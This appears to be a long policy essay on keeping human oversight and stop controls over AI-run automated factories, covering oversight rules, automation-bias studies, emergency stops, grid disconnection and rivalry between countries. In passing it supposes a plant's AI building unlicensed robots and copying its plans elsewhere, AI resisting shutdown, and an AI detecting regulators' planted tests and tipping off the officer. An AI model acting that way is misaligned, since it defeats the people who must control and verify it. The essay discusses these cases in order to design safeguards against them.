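Suppose an officer must approve each new production line at a robot plant. The officer needs information from sources other than the AI that proposed the line, enough time to check that information, and the competence to understand it. The officer also needs the legal power to keep the line shut until the firm fixes any problem, and protection from dismissal so that the firm can't replace anyone who refuses approval. Personal liability gives the officer a reason not to approve lines carelessly.

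If an officer lacks one of these, the rest can be useless. Someone with full power to refuse but only 30 seconds per decision will approve nearly everything, and someone who is liable but can't refuse serves only to take the blame. The human representative in Argentina's bill could sign documents without having any of the six.

The officer's place in the process also matters. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes people "in the loop", who approve each decision, from those "on the loop", who watch and step in when something looks wrong, and those "over the loop", who set goals and review overall results. Production has to wait for a human only when the officer is in the loop.

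### The EU's oversight rule

The EU AI Act's rule on human oversight, set out on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people in charge can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, interpret their output, and override or stop them. Those people must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Another article requires companies that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Under the strictest provision, two competent people must separately confirm any remote identification by face or other biometric data before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

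Article 14 does not set a minimum time for decisions, require overseers to pass an examination or protect them from dismissal. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the duty to make people aware of automation bias is hard to enforce, and that by focusing on the makers of AI, the law neglects how design and working conditions cause the bias. Overseers who understand automation bias may still have too many cases to check.

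The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 14, along with other high-risk requirements, until at least 2 December 2027. It also weakened a separate duty to train staff. Companies must support their employees' understanding of AI but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

Factories are treated differently because the amending regulation took machinery out of Article 14's direct reach and directed the Commission to write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes this as relocating the protection. The new requirements should apply by 2 August 2028 and will cover AI that is itself a machine or a safety component of one. Software meant only for automation or for improving performance does not count as having a safety function. An AI that decided to build ten more production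 lines would therefore probably not be covered, unless its failure could endanger people or property.

For systems that remain under the AI Act, an exemption favours mass production. If a maker has lawfully sold one unit before the rules start, it can keep selling identical units without complying until it significantly changes the design. If the number of units doubled every year, 97% of those existing five years after the rules started would have been built under them, and all of these could still be exempt.

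### Britain's accountable managers

Britain introduced its Senior Managers and Certification Regime for finance in 2016, when confidence in the industry's supervision was low after the financial crisis. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is one of two regulators that run the regime. A bank needs a regulator's approval before it appoints someone to a senior role. According to the FCA's *Guidance on the duty of responsibility*, the bank must also submit a statement of what that person will manage.

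Simmons & Simmons' *Guidance on the duty of responsibility* sets out the legal test for punishing a manager. The firm must have broken a rule, the manager must have been responsible for the activity in question, and the manager must have failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. The regulator must prove the last part, as the law firm Doyle Clayton explains, and can then fine or ban the manager.

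Managers can be liable for technology that someone else runs. In 2023 Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 over a disastrous move to a new computer system. He had not done enough to check that the system's supplier was ready.

AI makes the manager's duty harder to define. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says one of the first problems is working out which senior manager is responsible, because many people may be involved. A parliamentary committee asked the FCA to explain by the end of 2026 how consumer protection rules apply to AI and what it expects of senior managers, according to BusinessWorld's *Britain needs ‘AI stress tests’ for financial services, lawmakers say*. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) gave examples of good and poor practice in October, but a lawyer quoted in Investment Week's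 *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) thought they did little to clarify what the regulator expects. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that in November the FCA reminded firms that they and their senior managers remain responsible when they use AI agents.

The word "reasonable" could become a weakness in an automated industry. If every competitor lets AI approve new factories unchecked, a manager who does the same can argue that nobody in that position would have done more. A regulator would therefore have to say in advance which checks it considers reasonable.

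The British regime is also getting lighter. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) describes a plan to halve the regime's burden, partly by letting firms fill some senior roles without prior approval. The government also intends to remove from statute the yearly certificates that firms issue to less senior staff. Several respondents to its consultation said the certificate had become a formality. Many of them were regulated firms with an interest in lighter rules, but the complaint is plausible, since some firms make thousands of these assessments. Another planned change would let regulators approve managers for a limited time or with conditions, which would suit a fast-growing industry because an officer's approval could expire when a plant doubled in size.

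### Licensed reactor operators

American nuclear plants come closest to giving people all six parts of real authority. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) long-standing rules for large reactors, only individually licensed operators and trainees they supervise may operate the controls. Applicants for the six-year licence take a written examination and an operating test. Once licensed, they take an operating test every year and a written examination at least every two years.

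A licensed operator must be at the controls whenever a nuclear reactor is running. Nobody may use other equipment that could affect the reactor's power without that operator's knowledge and consent. A site with one running reactor needs at least four licensed people on each shift, two of them senior operators, so five rotating crews require at least 20. Other rules limit working hours and bar employers from punishing staff for raising safety concerns.

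| Part of real authority | EU AI Act | British senior managers | US reactor operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Systems must let overseers interpret output and notice faults | No specific standard | Control-room instruments and alarms |
| Time | No minimum | No minimum | Minimum crew and limits on working hours |
| Competence | Training, but no examination | Firm and regulator assess fitness | Examinations and repeated tests |
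| Power to refuse | Overseer can override the system | Depends on the role | Operator must consent to changes in power |
| Protection from dismissal | None in Article 14 | General employment and whistle-blowing law | Ban on punishing staff who raise safety concerns |
| Personal liability | None for the overseer | Fine or ban | NRC can suspend or revoke the licence |

Even reactor operators depend on their employer, because their licences end when they leave the company. A factory rule could copy a stronger safeguard from the EU's data protection law, which forbids companies from dismissing or penalising their data protection officers for doing their job.

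The nuclear model works partly because a country has few reactors and they change slowly. If each robot plant needed 20 licensed people, 1,000 plants would need 20,000.

### Do people correct machines?

The operators at the Three Mile Island reactor were licensed when it partly melted down in 1979. A control-room light showed that the plant had sent a signal to close a valve, but they thought it meant the valve had closed, and cooling water kept escaping. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish examines this accident and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, and argues that the nearest human often takes the blame for a system they had little control over. She calls that person a "moral crumple zone" because their blame protects the technology and the company behind it, as the crumpling front of a car protects the driver.

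A later accident fits her account. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the safety driver, who was meant to watch the road and take over, pleaded guilty to endangerment.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require such oversight. He found that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the appearance of oversight helps agencies justify faulty systems. According to *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), Green concluded that this oversight works as a rubber stamp. The paper also cites psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that automation leaves people with monitoring, the job they do worst. Green would require agencies to show that their form of oversight works before relying on it, and a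 licensing authority could ask the same of a robot manufacturer.

For *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 online workers to check figures on greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had written the answers themselves. Each person checked ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which had a wrong answer. Participants corrected 82% of misspelt numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong place in the table, but only 31% of mistakes that required understanding the rules for counting emissions.

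People in the experiment flagged fewer answers as wrong when they had to supply the right ones themselves. An officer who must write a long report after each refusal, and none after an approval, would have a similar reason to approve. In the experiment, a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference, though it was only £0.75. People sceptical of AI caught more mistakes, but they also rejected more correct answers.

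Training doesn't solve the problem either. In a trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six invented patients in 75 minutes. All could consult ChatGPT's suggestions, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half the doctors were given error-free suggestions and scored 84.9% on average. The other half, whose suggestions contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases, scored 73.3%. The gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only those three cases, the gap on them was about 28 points. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

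Long experience helps people somewhat to resist wrong suggestions from an AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

None of these participants was a full-time officer with legal responsibility for one plant, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Officers who know their plant well might do better. But a machine can easily check for misspelt numbers, so the mistakes that matter most in an AI-run factory will probably resemble the ones people caught only 31% of the time.

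### Review as a throttle

Suppose each plant needs *a* hours of human review a year, and *N* officers each work *H* hours. The number of plants cannot then exceed

Q = NH / a

If *H* and *a* stay the same, the industry grows no faster than the number of officers. With 100 officers who can each supervise ten plants, a country can have 1,000 plants. If the number of plants doubles every year for ten years, the country needs 102,400 officers. The last column of the table shows what happens if it keeps only 100 officers, each working 2,000 hours a year.

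| Years | Plants | Officers needed at ten plants each | Review per plant a year with 100 officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 200 hours |
| 2 | 4,000 | 400 | 50 hours |
| 5 | 32,000 | 3,200 | 6 hours 15 minutes |
| 10 | 1,024,000 | 102,400 | 12 minutes |

Training officers that quickly would be hard. If training took two years and the number of officers had to double every year, the country would need three trainees for every working officer, not counting retirements or failures. Working officers would presumably have to teach the trainees, which would leave less time for review. If the number of officers grew by 10% a year instead, the number of plants could double only about every seven years.

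A country's ordinary workforce would run short much later. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. If production doubled every year, that would take a little over four years, or about ten years if people had to do only one task in 1,000. Binder expects firms to automate the last tasks before they run out of workers, but a law that reserved approval for humans would forbid them from automating that task.

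His calculation assumes that anyone freed from another job can do the work that remains. Human review therefore limits growth early only if few people are qualified to do it. A government could then adjust the pace of industry by changing the pass mark for the officers' examination or the number of training places. Firms would have a strong reason to call for an easier examination.

Officers could also remove the limit by spending less time on each plant. If the number of officers grew by 10% a year and the time per plant fell by 45% a year, output could double every year. A firm might have an officer approve one design and then copy it a thousand times. Relying on one approval is defensible for the design, but it doesn't establish whether a particular site has enough trained staff or stores its chemicals safely.

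### Protecting the quality of review

A maximum caseload would set by law how much time an officer has for each plant. But if the limit were simply ten plants per officer, a firm could get around it by building larger plants. The NRC has accepted a plan for three licensed operators to run up to 12 small reactors, designed by NuScale, from one control room. That is a sixteenth as many operators per reactor as at a large single-reactor site, though the difference per megawatt is small. A caseload limit for factories would likewise have to count robots or output as well as buildings.

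A caseload limit also does not ensure that officers pay attention. Regulators could test this by secretly inserting dangerous proposals among the real ones and checking whether the officer rejects them. If the pass mark were 16 out of 20 planted proposals, an officer who caught half of all dangerous proposals would pass less than 1% of the time, and one who caught 90% would pass about 96% of the time. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that such a test must also measure whether people leave correct output alone. Otherwise an officer could get full marks by rejecting everything.

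The test cases have to resemble the faults that matter. An officer who found every mistyped number in a safety report might still miss a fault that only someone who understood the plant would notice. The firm's AI might also recognise a test and warn the officer, so the regulator would have to send its cases through the firm's normal channels. It would then need a block to stop the plant from carrying out a dangerous test proposal if the officer approved it.

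Random deep audits could find faults that nobody thought to introduce deliberately. A team would choose a few approvals and reconstruct each from the original data, perhaps over several weeks. The number of audits needed to estimate the industry's average error rate hardly rises as the industry grows, so 300 a year could be enough for a million plants. But the chance that any particular plant would be audited would fall from 30% when there are 1,000 plants to less than 1% after five yearly doublings, and fines would have to rise steeply to deter carelessness as well as before. Audits are also bad at finding rare dangers. If one plant in 100,000 were dangerous, 300 audits would have about a 0.3% chance of including one.

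If an AI screened proposals and sent officers only the most worrying one in 50, 100 officers could cover as many plants as 5,000 could without it, enough to keep up with more than five doublings in the number of plants. But they would never see a danger that the AI had missed. If the reviewing AI were the same model as the one running the plant, both might make the same mistake. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) tests whether AI systems that look for security flaws in software rely too much on their own tools, as people do.

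Even a good AI reviewer could make its human partner less careful. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when AI output is harder to check, and that explanations do not reliably help. A better-supported remedy is to make officers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* notes that this reduces overreliance, but that people prefer designs without it. It also takes more time, so firms would probably dislike it as much as officers would.

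### Why firms prefer nominal officers

A careful officer puts a firm at a disadvantage when its competitors are growing quickly. Suppose two firms could each double in size every year, but one has officers who add a month's wait to every expansion. Under Binder's formula for delays, that firm would be about 17% smaller than its rival after five years. It would bear all of that loss but receive only part of the benefit, because the accident its officers prevented might have harmed mostly other people.

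A uniform rule removes much of this disadvantage, since every firm has to wait. But each firm still has a reason to hire the most agreeable officers it can find and to give them as little to do as the law permits. Without threatening anyone, a firm could pay officers a bonus linked to output, or not renew the contracts of those who refuse too often.

Records of the officers' work would help show whether their authority is real. An officer who approves 1,000 proposals in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each. If the firm had to keep a signed log like the one in Delaware's draft law, a regulator could compare the time between approvals with the length of the documents. The regulator could also check whether officers opened the original data or only the AI's summary, and whether those who refused expensive projects kept their jobs.

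A low rate of refusal proves little by itself, because a good AI may make few bad proposals. A firm could also produce refusals by having its AI submit a few obviously bad ideas. Refusals that cost the firm money are better evidence, and so are officers' decisions on cases planted to test them. An inspector could interview officers without warning and ask them to explain a recent approval and what would have made them refuse it. If an officer has the power to halt production, the inspector could ask for a demonstration.

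The government could also choose the officers itself. The NRC stations its own inspectors at nuclear plants, alongside the operators the companies employ. A regulator could similarly hire officers for automated plants, move them between sites, and pay them from a levy on the plants. Firms could then neither dismiss the officers nor reward them for approving quickly. The officers might still grow too friendly with the managers they saw every day. The size of the regulator's staff would also limit how fast the industry could grow, so firms would shift their lobbying to the regulator's budget.

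## Stop controls for automated plants

Halting a production line that is already running requires a stop control, whereas an officer can keep a new line from opening by withholding approval. A stop control can work at any of four levels.

| What stops | Who usually decides | How fast | What can keep going |
|---|---|---|---|
| One machine | Anyone nearby, or a sensor | Seconds | The rest of the plant |
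| A whole plant | A supervisor or an automatic safety system | Seconds to hours | The firm's other plants |
| The power supply | The grid operator, through the local utility | Minutes to hours | Anything with batteries or generators |
| The firm's legal right to operate | A regulator or court | Days to months | Machines whose owner ignores the order |

Engineers have long experience with the controls for machines and plants. The electricity controls exist to protect the grid, and the legal control is the power to suspend a licence, described earlier.

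### The emergency stop

The international standard ISO 13850 covers the emergency stop button, which is red on a yellow background. Pressing it must override everything else the machine is doing, in every operating mode. Some machines then cut power to their motors immediately, while others brake before cutting it, which is safer for a robot arm holding something heavy.

The European Union's machinery regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), makes similar principles law. A stop control must take priority over any start control, and nothing may block a stop command once it is given. If machines work together, a stop control must also stop connected equipment that would be dangerous to leave running. A machine that loses its power or network connection must still be able to stop, without dropping what it holds.

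According to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, the regulation applies from 20 January 2027. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that machines that reach the EU market before then fall under a 2006 directive. The regulation treats a company that builds machines for its own use as a manufacturer, so a factory that made its own robots would still have to comply.

After an emergency stop, the machine must stay off until somebody releases the button. Releasing it only permits a restart, which takes a separate action. If releasing the button restarted the machine, it could start moving while someone was still inside it or before anyone had fixed the fault.

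This protection has a gap in a plant without people. After other kinds of stoppage, a machine in automatic mode may restart by itself if that creates no hazardous situation, and the regulation defines risk in terms of injury or damage to health. An AI building more robots than its licence allowed might endanger nobody nearby, so its machines might be allowed to restart. The regulation also requires "an appropriate operation" to release an emergency stop, but does not specify that a person must do it. A law on automated plants would have to name the people who may lift a stop.

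Under an additional rule for mobile robots, a remote supervisor may only stop an autonomous machine, start it or move it to safety, and only while able to see its surroundings. The machine must not operate unless this supervision is active. The rule does not limit how many machines one person may supervise.

### Why safety systems are separate

A stop button is of little use if nobody notices the danger. IEC 61511, a standard for chemical plants, refineries and similar sites, covers automatic safety systems that have their own sensors, computer, and valves or switches. Each system monitors a few quantities, such as pressure or temperature. If one crosses a set limit, the system puts the plant into a safe state and normally keeps it there until somebody resets the system.

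The safety system is separate from the ordinary controls so that one fault cannot disable both. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005, a gauge stuck while a tank was filling, and the ordinary controls let the petrol keep flowing. An independent switch should have stopped the flow, but workers had left it in a position where it could not operate. The tank overflowed and the vapour exploded.

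AI systems may resist being stopped, which is another reason to keep the safety system out of their control. The EU regulation already forbids a machine from changing its own safety settings in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation, even while it is learning.

Buncefield also shows why engineers test safety devices. If a device fails unnoticed at an average rate of λ a year, and engineers test it every *T* years, the chance that it won't work when needed is roughly

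P = λT/2

A device that fails about once in 50 years has a 1% chance of being broken when needed if engineers test it once a year. Monthly tests cut the chance to 0.08%, within the range for the third of the standard's four reliability grades. But a failure rate that is tolerable in one plant may be too high across an industry. At that rate, if 1,000 plants each needed an emergency shutdown once a year, about one shutdown a year would fail. If the number of plants then doubled ten times, about 850 would fail each year, unless the devices improved or engineers tested them more often.

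AI could also become part of the safety system. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) imagine a forklift that doesn't brake because its AI fails to recognise a person. Nobody can find out why the AI failed, because the truck kept no record. The machinery regulation partly addresses this problem by requiring machines that learn and act autonomously to store data on safety decisions for a year. However, the records exist only to show national authorities that the machine complies, so this rule would give an injured worker no right to them.

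### Cutting the power in Texas

Texas has the most developed rules for disconnecting large electricity users. Legislators passed Senate Bill 6, which Governor Abbott signed in June 2025, in response to a forecast by the grid operator, ERCOT. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) reports that ERCOT expected demand to grow by 130 to 150 GW by 2030, compared with a peak of 86 GW in 2024.

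The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* sets different rules for electricity users based on their size, connection and backup supply. New or expanded sites above 75 MW must disclose any generators that can supply at least half of their demand. In a power shortage, ERCOT must first use nearly all the reserves it can buy on the market. It may then direct the local utility to make those sites run on their generators or use less electricity.

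Another part of the act applies to users of any size that connect directly to the high-voltage grid after 31 December 2025. Before connecting them, the utility must prepare a way to cut their supply during forced blackouts, including any equipment needed. The law firm Butler Snow notes that only critical users are exempt. A separate voluntary programme, which Utility Dive describes as the counterpart to the compulsory cuts, lets sites of 75 MW or more sell reductions in their demand, with at least 24 hours' notice.

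These powers would make a poor stop control for a dangerous factory. ERCOT can use them only to protect the grid, so an official worried about a factory's AI could not invoke them. A site with enough generators could keep producing without grid power. The act also exempts critical industrial customers, a category in Texas law for sites where losing power would endanger life on the premises. A firm could therefore design a plant to be dangerous without electricity and then argue that nobody may cut it off. To prevent that, a licensing authority could refuse to license any plant that cannot safely lose its main power supply.

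In July 2026 Texas's utility regulator approved an AI data centre beside a wind farm on condition that the centre cut its power use rapidly in emergencies. Wilden (2026), in *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm*, describes the decision as a possible template for similar projects. The act gives ERCOT 120 days to study such an arrangement and the regulator another 60 to decide. If the regulator misses that deadline, the act treats the arrangement as approved. A licensing system for fast-growing firms should avoid that concession.

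In September the Texas PUC adopted its rules for connecting large electricity users. They are weaker than the version it proposed in March, according to *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026). The regulator dropped a non-refundable fee and gave developers more time to start drawing power.

Another rule requires data centres to stay connected through brief grid disturbances. Webb (2026) reports in *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* that the regulator adopted it unanimously in July to prevent cascading blackouts. DiGangi (2026), in *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers*, quotes a regulator staff member warning that the danger grows with every large computing site that connects.

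An emergency stop for automated industry could destabilize the power grid. If robot factories in Texas were using 20 GW and all disconnected at once, the grid would suddenly lose demand equal to nearly a quarter of its 2024 peak. Power stations could not reduce their output that fast, and some would probably shut down to avoid damage, cutting off power to homes and hospitals too. A large stop would have to proceed in steps over minutes or hours, with the grid operator involved.

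### Shutting down the AI

A government could also target the AI that directs the machines. California's legislature tried this in 2024 with SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant halting the training and every copy of the model under its control, including modified versions. The developer would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, mainly because it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them.

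Even if SB 1047 had become law, it would not have covered a factory that ran a downloaded model on its own chips, because the developer would no longer have controlled that copy. A shutdown would be more effective but riskier for a factory that depended on a distant data centre. Thousands of robots could lose their instructions mid-task, so each would need enough local software to put down its load and stop safely.

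Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft from September 2026, sets out how the company wants its models to behave. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page document that should guide development from 2027. The code aims to keep humans in meaningful control of the development of superintelligence. *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman called it a constitution of sorts for future models.

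A model trained to accept human control would be easier to stop, but the plant would still need a stop control that is independent of the model. Engineers who follow IEC 61511 do not rely on the ordinary controller to shut itself down when it fails, and they should not rely on an AI that runs a plant to do so either.

### One plant, step by step

Suppose an automated battery factory in Texas has 1,000 robots and draws 100 MW. At two in the morning, the human officer on duty finds that the AI has started building 200 robots that the licence does not allow. Nothing is overheating and nobody is hurt, so no automatic system reacts. The times below are illustrative, and Texas has no law that would permit the later steps.

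| Time | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | The robots in the assembly area stop | The officer |
| 30 minutes | The other lines finish the pieces in hand and stop, and the ovens start to cool | The officer |
| 4 hours | The utility disconnects the production circuits | The regulator |
| 3 days | The regulator confirms or lifts the suspension | The regulator |
| 30 days | The owner can challenge the suspension at a hearing | A court or panel |

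The officer must be able to stop the plant before having to justify the decision. If the law required a hearing first, the AI could finish all 200 robots while the lawyers were preparing for it. A wrong stop loses a few days of output, so it makes sense to let the officer stop the plant alone but require both the officer and the regulator to agree before it restarts.

The factory uses flammable solvents and stores charged batteries, so its ventilation, cooling, gas detectors and fire protection have to stay on during a shutdown, as do the lights and cameras for the inspectors. If this equipment takes 5 MW of the factory's 100 MW, the utility can disconnect the other 95 MW only if the equipment is on separate circuits. Adding those circuits to a finished plant would be expensive, so the licence should require them before construction.

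The officer has to stop the mobile robots before the utility disconnects the plant, because a robot with a full battery can work for hours after a power cut. Inspectors would then isolate the robots' batteries and check whether the AI had sent its plans to another site.

Whether anyone orders a stop depends partly on who pays for it. Suppose a day's closure costs the owner $2 million, and an accident would cost society $500 million. Closing for the day is worthwhile for society if the chance of an accident that day is above 0.4%. But a firm with only $100 million in assets cannot lose more than that, so its owners would prefer to keep running until the chance reached 2%. If the chance is between 0.4% and 2%, a firm acting in its own interest would keep the plant running even though closing it would be better for society.

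A fund financed by all plants could close that gap. In this example the firm bears a fifth of the harm, so it should also bear a fifth of the cost of stopping, with the fund paying the other $1.6 million a day. The firm would then choose to stop at 0.4%, the best level for society. But it might also claim for "precautionary" stops whenever demand was weak. To prevent this, the fund could pay only when the regulator agreed that the officer had good reason to act, and a firm that had broken its licence should get nothing. Texas's act similarly creates a market for voluntary reductions but provides no payment for compulsory ones.

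### When too much depends on the plants

Closing one battery factory inconveniences its customers, but they can buy from another. A government that wanted to stop most automated plants at once would have to consider how to maintain the food supply.

Suppose a country holds enough of a medicine for *S* days of normal use, and automated plants make a share *a* of the supply. If those plants stop and the others continue as before, the stock lasts

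D = S/a

With a 30-day stock of medicine, the country could keep the automated plants closed for 300 days if they made a tenth of its supply, but for only 33 days if they made nine-tenths. Investigating a serious fault in an AI system could easily take longer than that. Ministers would know that patients would die if the plants stayed closed, while the danger from the AI might never materialise. They would probably restart the plants, or never close them at all.

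Japan showed that a country can shut down an important industry if it has an alternative. Its nuclear reactors had supplied almost a third of its electricity, but all of them were offline within 14 months of the Fukushima accident in March 2011. Older gas and oil plants replaced most of the lost power, at great expense in imported fuel, and people used less electricity. An automated economy that had scrapped its older factories would not have this kind of backup.

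Dependence on automated plants grows gradually, so a stop control may become unusable within a few years of its creation. A regulator could publish *D* for food, medicine and electricity every year. If *D* fell below the time an investigation was likely to take, firms would have to hold larger stocks or keep other capacity ready.

### Stopping in stages

The least painful stop would bar factories from adding robots or production lines but let them keep making food and medicine. A government could maintain this for months, because people would lose only future growth. Since robots wear out, the rule could copy China's swap system for smelters and allow a new robot only when an old one is scrapped.

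If the danger continued, the government could close plants that make luxuries, then all others except essential suppliers, and finally the essential suppliers too. A freeze on expansion would give inspectors time to catch up if growth had outpaced supervision, but it would not help if the existing robots were themselves dangerous.

A shutdown can also be staged by the software that plants run. If a fault lies in an AI model that directs 1,000 plants, closing only the plant where somebody noticed it leaves 999 others with the same fault. The EU regulation requires machines to identify the software they need to operate safely. A regulator could keep a register of similar information and use it to stop every plant in its jurisdiction that runs the faulty version, but it could not stop plants elsewhere.

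Aviation regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX worldwide in March 2019, after two crashes linked to its flight-control software. Passengers could still travel because airlines had other aircraft. If one AI model ran every food plant, a regulator could not stop it without halting food production. Limiting how much of any essential good may depend on a single model would keep a shutdown practical, but it would also require firms to run some plants with a model they considered worse.

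### The danger of a single switch

A single national switch that could halt every automated plant would be quick to use, but it would also be valuable to an attacker. In 2017, hackers planted malware known as Triton in the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. The controllers shut the plant down, which led investigators to the intrusion. The attack shows that even a separate safety system is vulnerable if outsiders can reach it over a network.

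Replacing a single stop switch with regional ones reduces the damage from an attack but makes a complete stop less certain. If each of 100 regions had its own switch, and each switch worked 99% of the time independently of the others, the chance that all 100 worked would be only 37%.

Engineers face the same trade-off with sensors, and often install three and act when any two detect danger. Suppose each sensor has a 1% chance of missing a real danger and a 1% chance of a false alarm. Requiring two of the three lowers both chances to about 0.03%. A government could divide its authority similarly, for example between a regulator, the grid operator and a court, any two of which could order a stop. The calculation assumes that the three bodies fail independently. If all relied on the same AI for advice, or received orders through the same network, one attack could mislead them all.

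Most switches send a command to stop, so a plant that has lost contact keeps running. The alternative is a permission that expires unless somebody renews it. The EU regulation already uses this method for remote-controlled mobile machines, which must stop if they do not receive a valid signal within a set time. An expiring permission would also stop stolen robots and plants whose owners had cut the connection, unless someone had tampered with the receiver. But anyone who jammed the renewal signal could halt the country's factories. Long permissions for essential plants, perhaps 30 days, and short ones for construction robots would reduce that risk while still letting a government stop expansion quickly.

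### Drills and local fallback

The formula for testing safety devices also supports regular drills. A stop order depends on telephone numbers, spare keys and people who remember what to do, all of which can fail unnoticed. Four drills a year, each stopping production for a full day, would reduce a plant's annual output by about 1%. Regulators could stagger the drills so that no region loses much of its supply at once. They could also hold some without warning, because a firm that knows the date can fill its warehouses and bring in extra staff.

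Drills would also reveal unrecorded dependencies. A hospital might discover that its oxygen supplier used the same AI model as the factory under test. Learning this during a planned one-day stop is much less harmful than learning it in an emergency.

Local fallback lets essential plants run without the AI that normally directs them, using simpler software or human operators. This capacity would take up a smaller share of industrial output as the economy grew, because people need about the same amount of food and medicine however many robots there are. If it equalled 20% of output today, it would equal about 0.6% after output had doubled five times.

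It would be hard to keep people able to run an essential plant when its automation is stopped. Operators who never run a plant lose the skill, and a factory designed for robots may have no space or controls for them. A licence could require each essential plant to run for a week every year under a human fallback crew. If the crew could supply only half the normal amount, the regulator would know to plan for rationing before ordering a stop.

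## Enforcement between rival countries

Licences and stop controls work only inside the country that imposes them. If automated industry makes a country richer and stronger, a government that restricts it has to worry about governments that do not.

### "Someone would say yes"

Binder expects regulation to slow the spread of robots but doubts that it could stop them, because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere and would be extremely profitable. If one American state banned the robots, firms would build in another state, which would collect the wealth. If the United States gave them up and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing the robots and the AI. The temptation would persist because any country that gave in would be much richer within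 a few years, and Binder concludes that someone would.

A government that did not care about wealth might still allow automated expansion because it feared its neighbours' military power. Binder notes that war planners paid for Leontief's input-output tables to learn how quickly industry could produce arms. An automated economy would need no workers to build weapons and fewer and fewer soldiers to use them, so a country with a small population could outgun a much larger one.

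Suppose two countries start with equal industries. One lets its industry double every year, and the other allows one doubling every three years. After six years, the permissive country has 64 times its original industry and the cautious one has four times, a gap of 16 to 1. More generally, the permissive country's size relative to the cautious one is

R = R₀ × 2^(*t*/*a* − *t*/*b*)

R₀ is the starting ratio, *t* is the time in years, and *a* and *b* are the doubling times of the permissive and the cautious country. With doubling times of one and three years, the ratio doubles every 18 months. A permissive country that began with a tenth of its rival's industry would catch up in about five years, or about ten if it began with a hundredth.

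The example assumes that the permissive country is fully automated from the first day. In Binder's model of the changeover, electricity output only quadruples in the first six years, equivalent to doubling every three years. By this measure, the limit would barely slow a country at first, and the country would fall behind only later. Robots and machine tools would multiply much sooner, so a limit on those would restrict growth earlier.

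### What the permissive country would have to import

A small country could not easily start an industrial explosion alone. It would need advanced chips, and the few companies that design or make them are all in the United States, in China or in places that Scott Alexander (Astral Codex Ten) thinks one of the two can control. Renting computing power abroad would involve the same two governments, at least for now. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

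A country would also need robots and the machines that make them. The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* says China leads the United States in humanoid and industrial robots, computer-controlled machine tools, batteries, power plants and electricity. A country would struggle to find replacements if Washington and Beijing both refused to supply it, but if only one refused, it could get most of what it needed from the other. Binder's argument is therefore much stronger if the two largest powers disagree than if they cooperate.

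Fast growth would also make an embargo more effective. Suppose a country has stockpiled enough chips to build robots for two years at its present rate. If its robot production doubles every year, the chips will run out in about 15 months. But an embargo has to come early. Once automated factories can make their own machine tools and motors, other countries can withhold only the goods that are still too hard to copy, and chips would probably be the last of these.

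None of this would restrain China itself, which already makes nearly everything an automated economy needs except the best chips. An American embargo could slow China's AI development but could not cut the country off from robots.

### Hiding an industry

Factories are harder to hide than software. Friedman, who is sceptical of Plan A, accepts that large data centres, advanced chip factories and power infrastructure are relatively easy to observe. Satellites can't count the robots inside a factory, but a growing industry also needs more buildings, power lines, ore and trucks every year, and these are easier to see.

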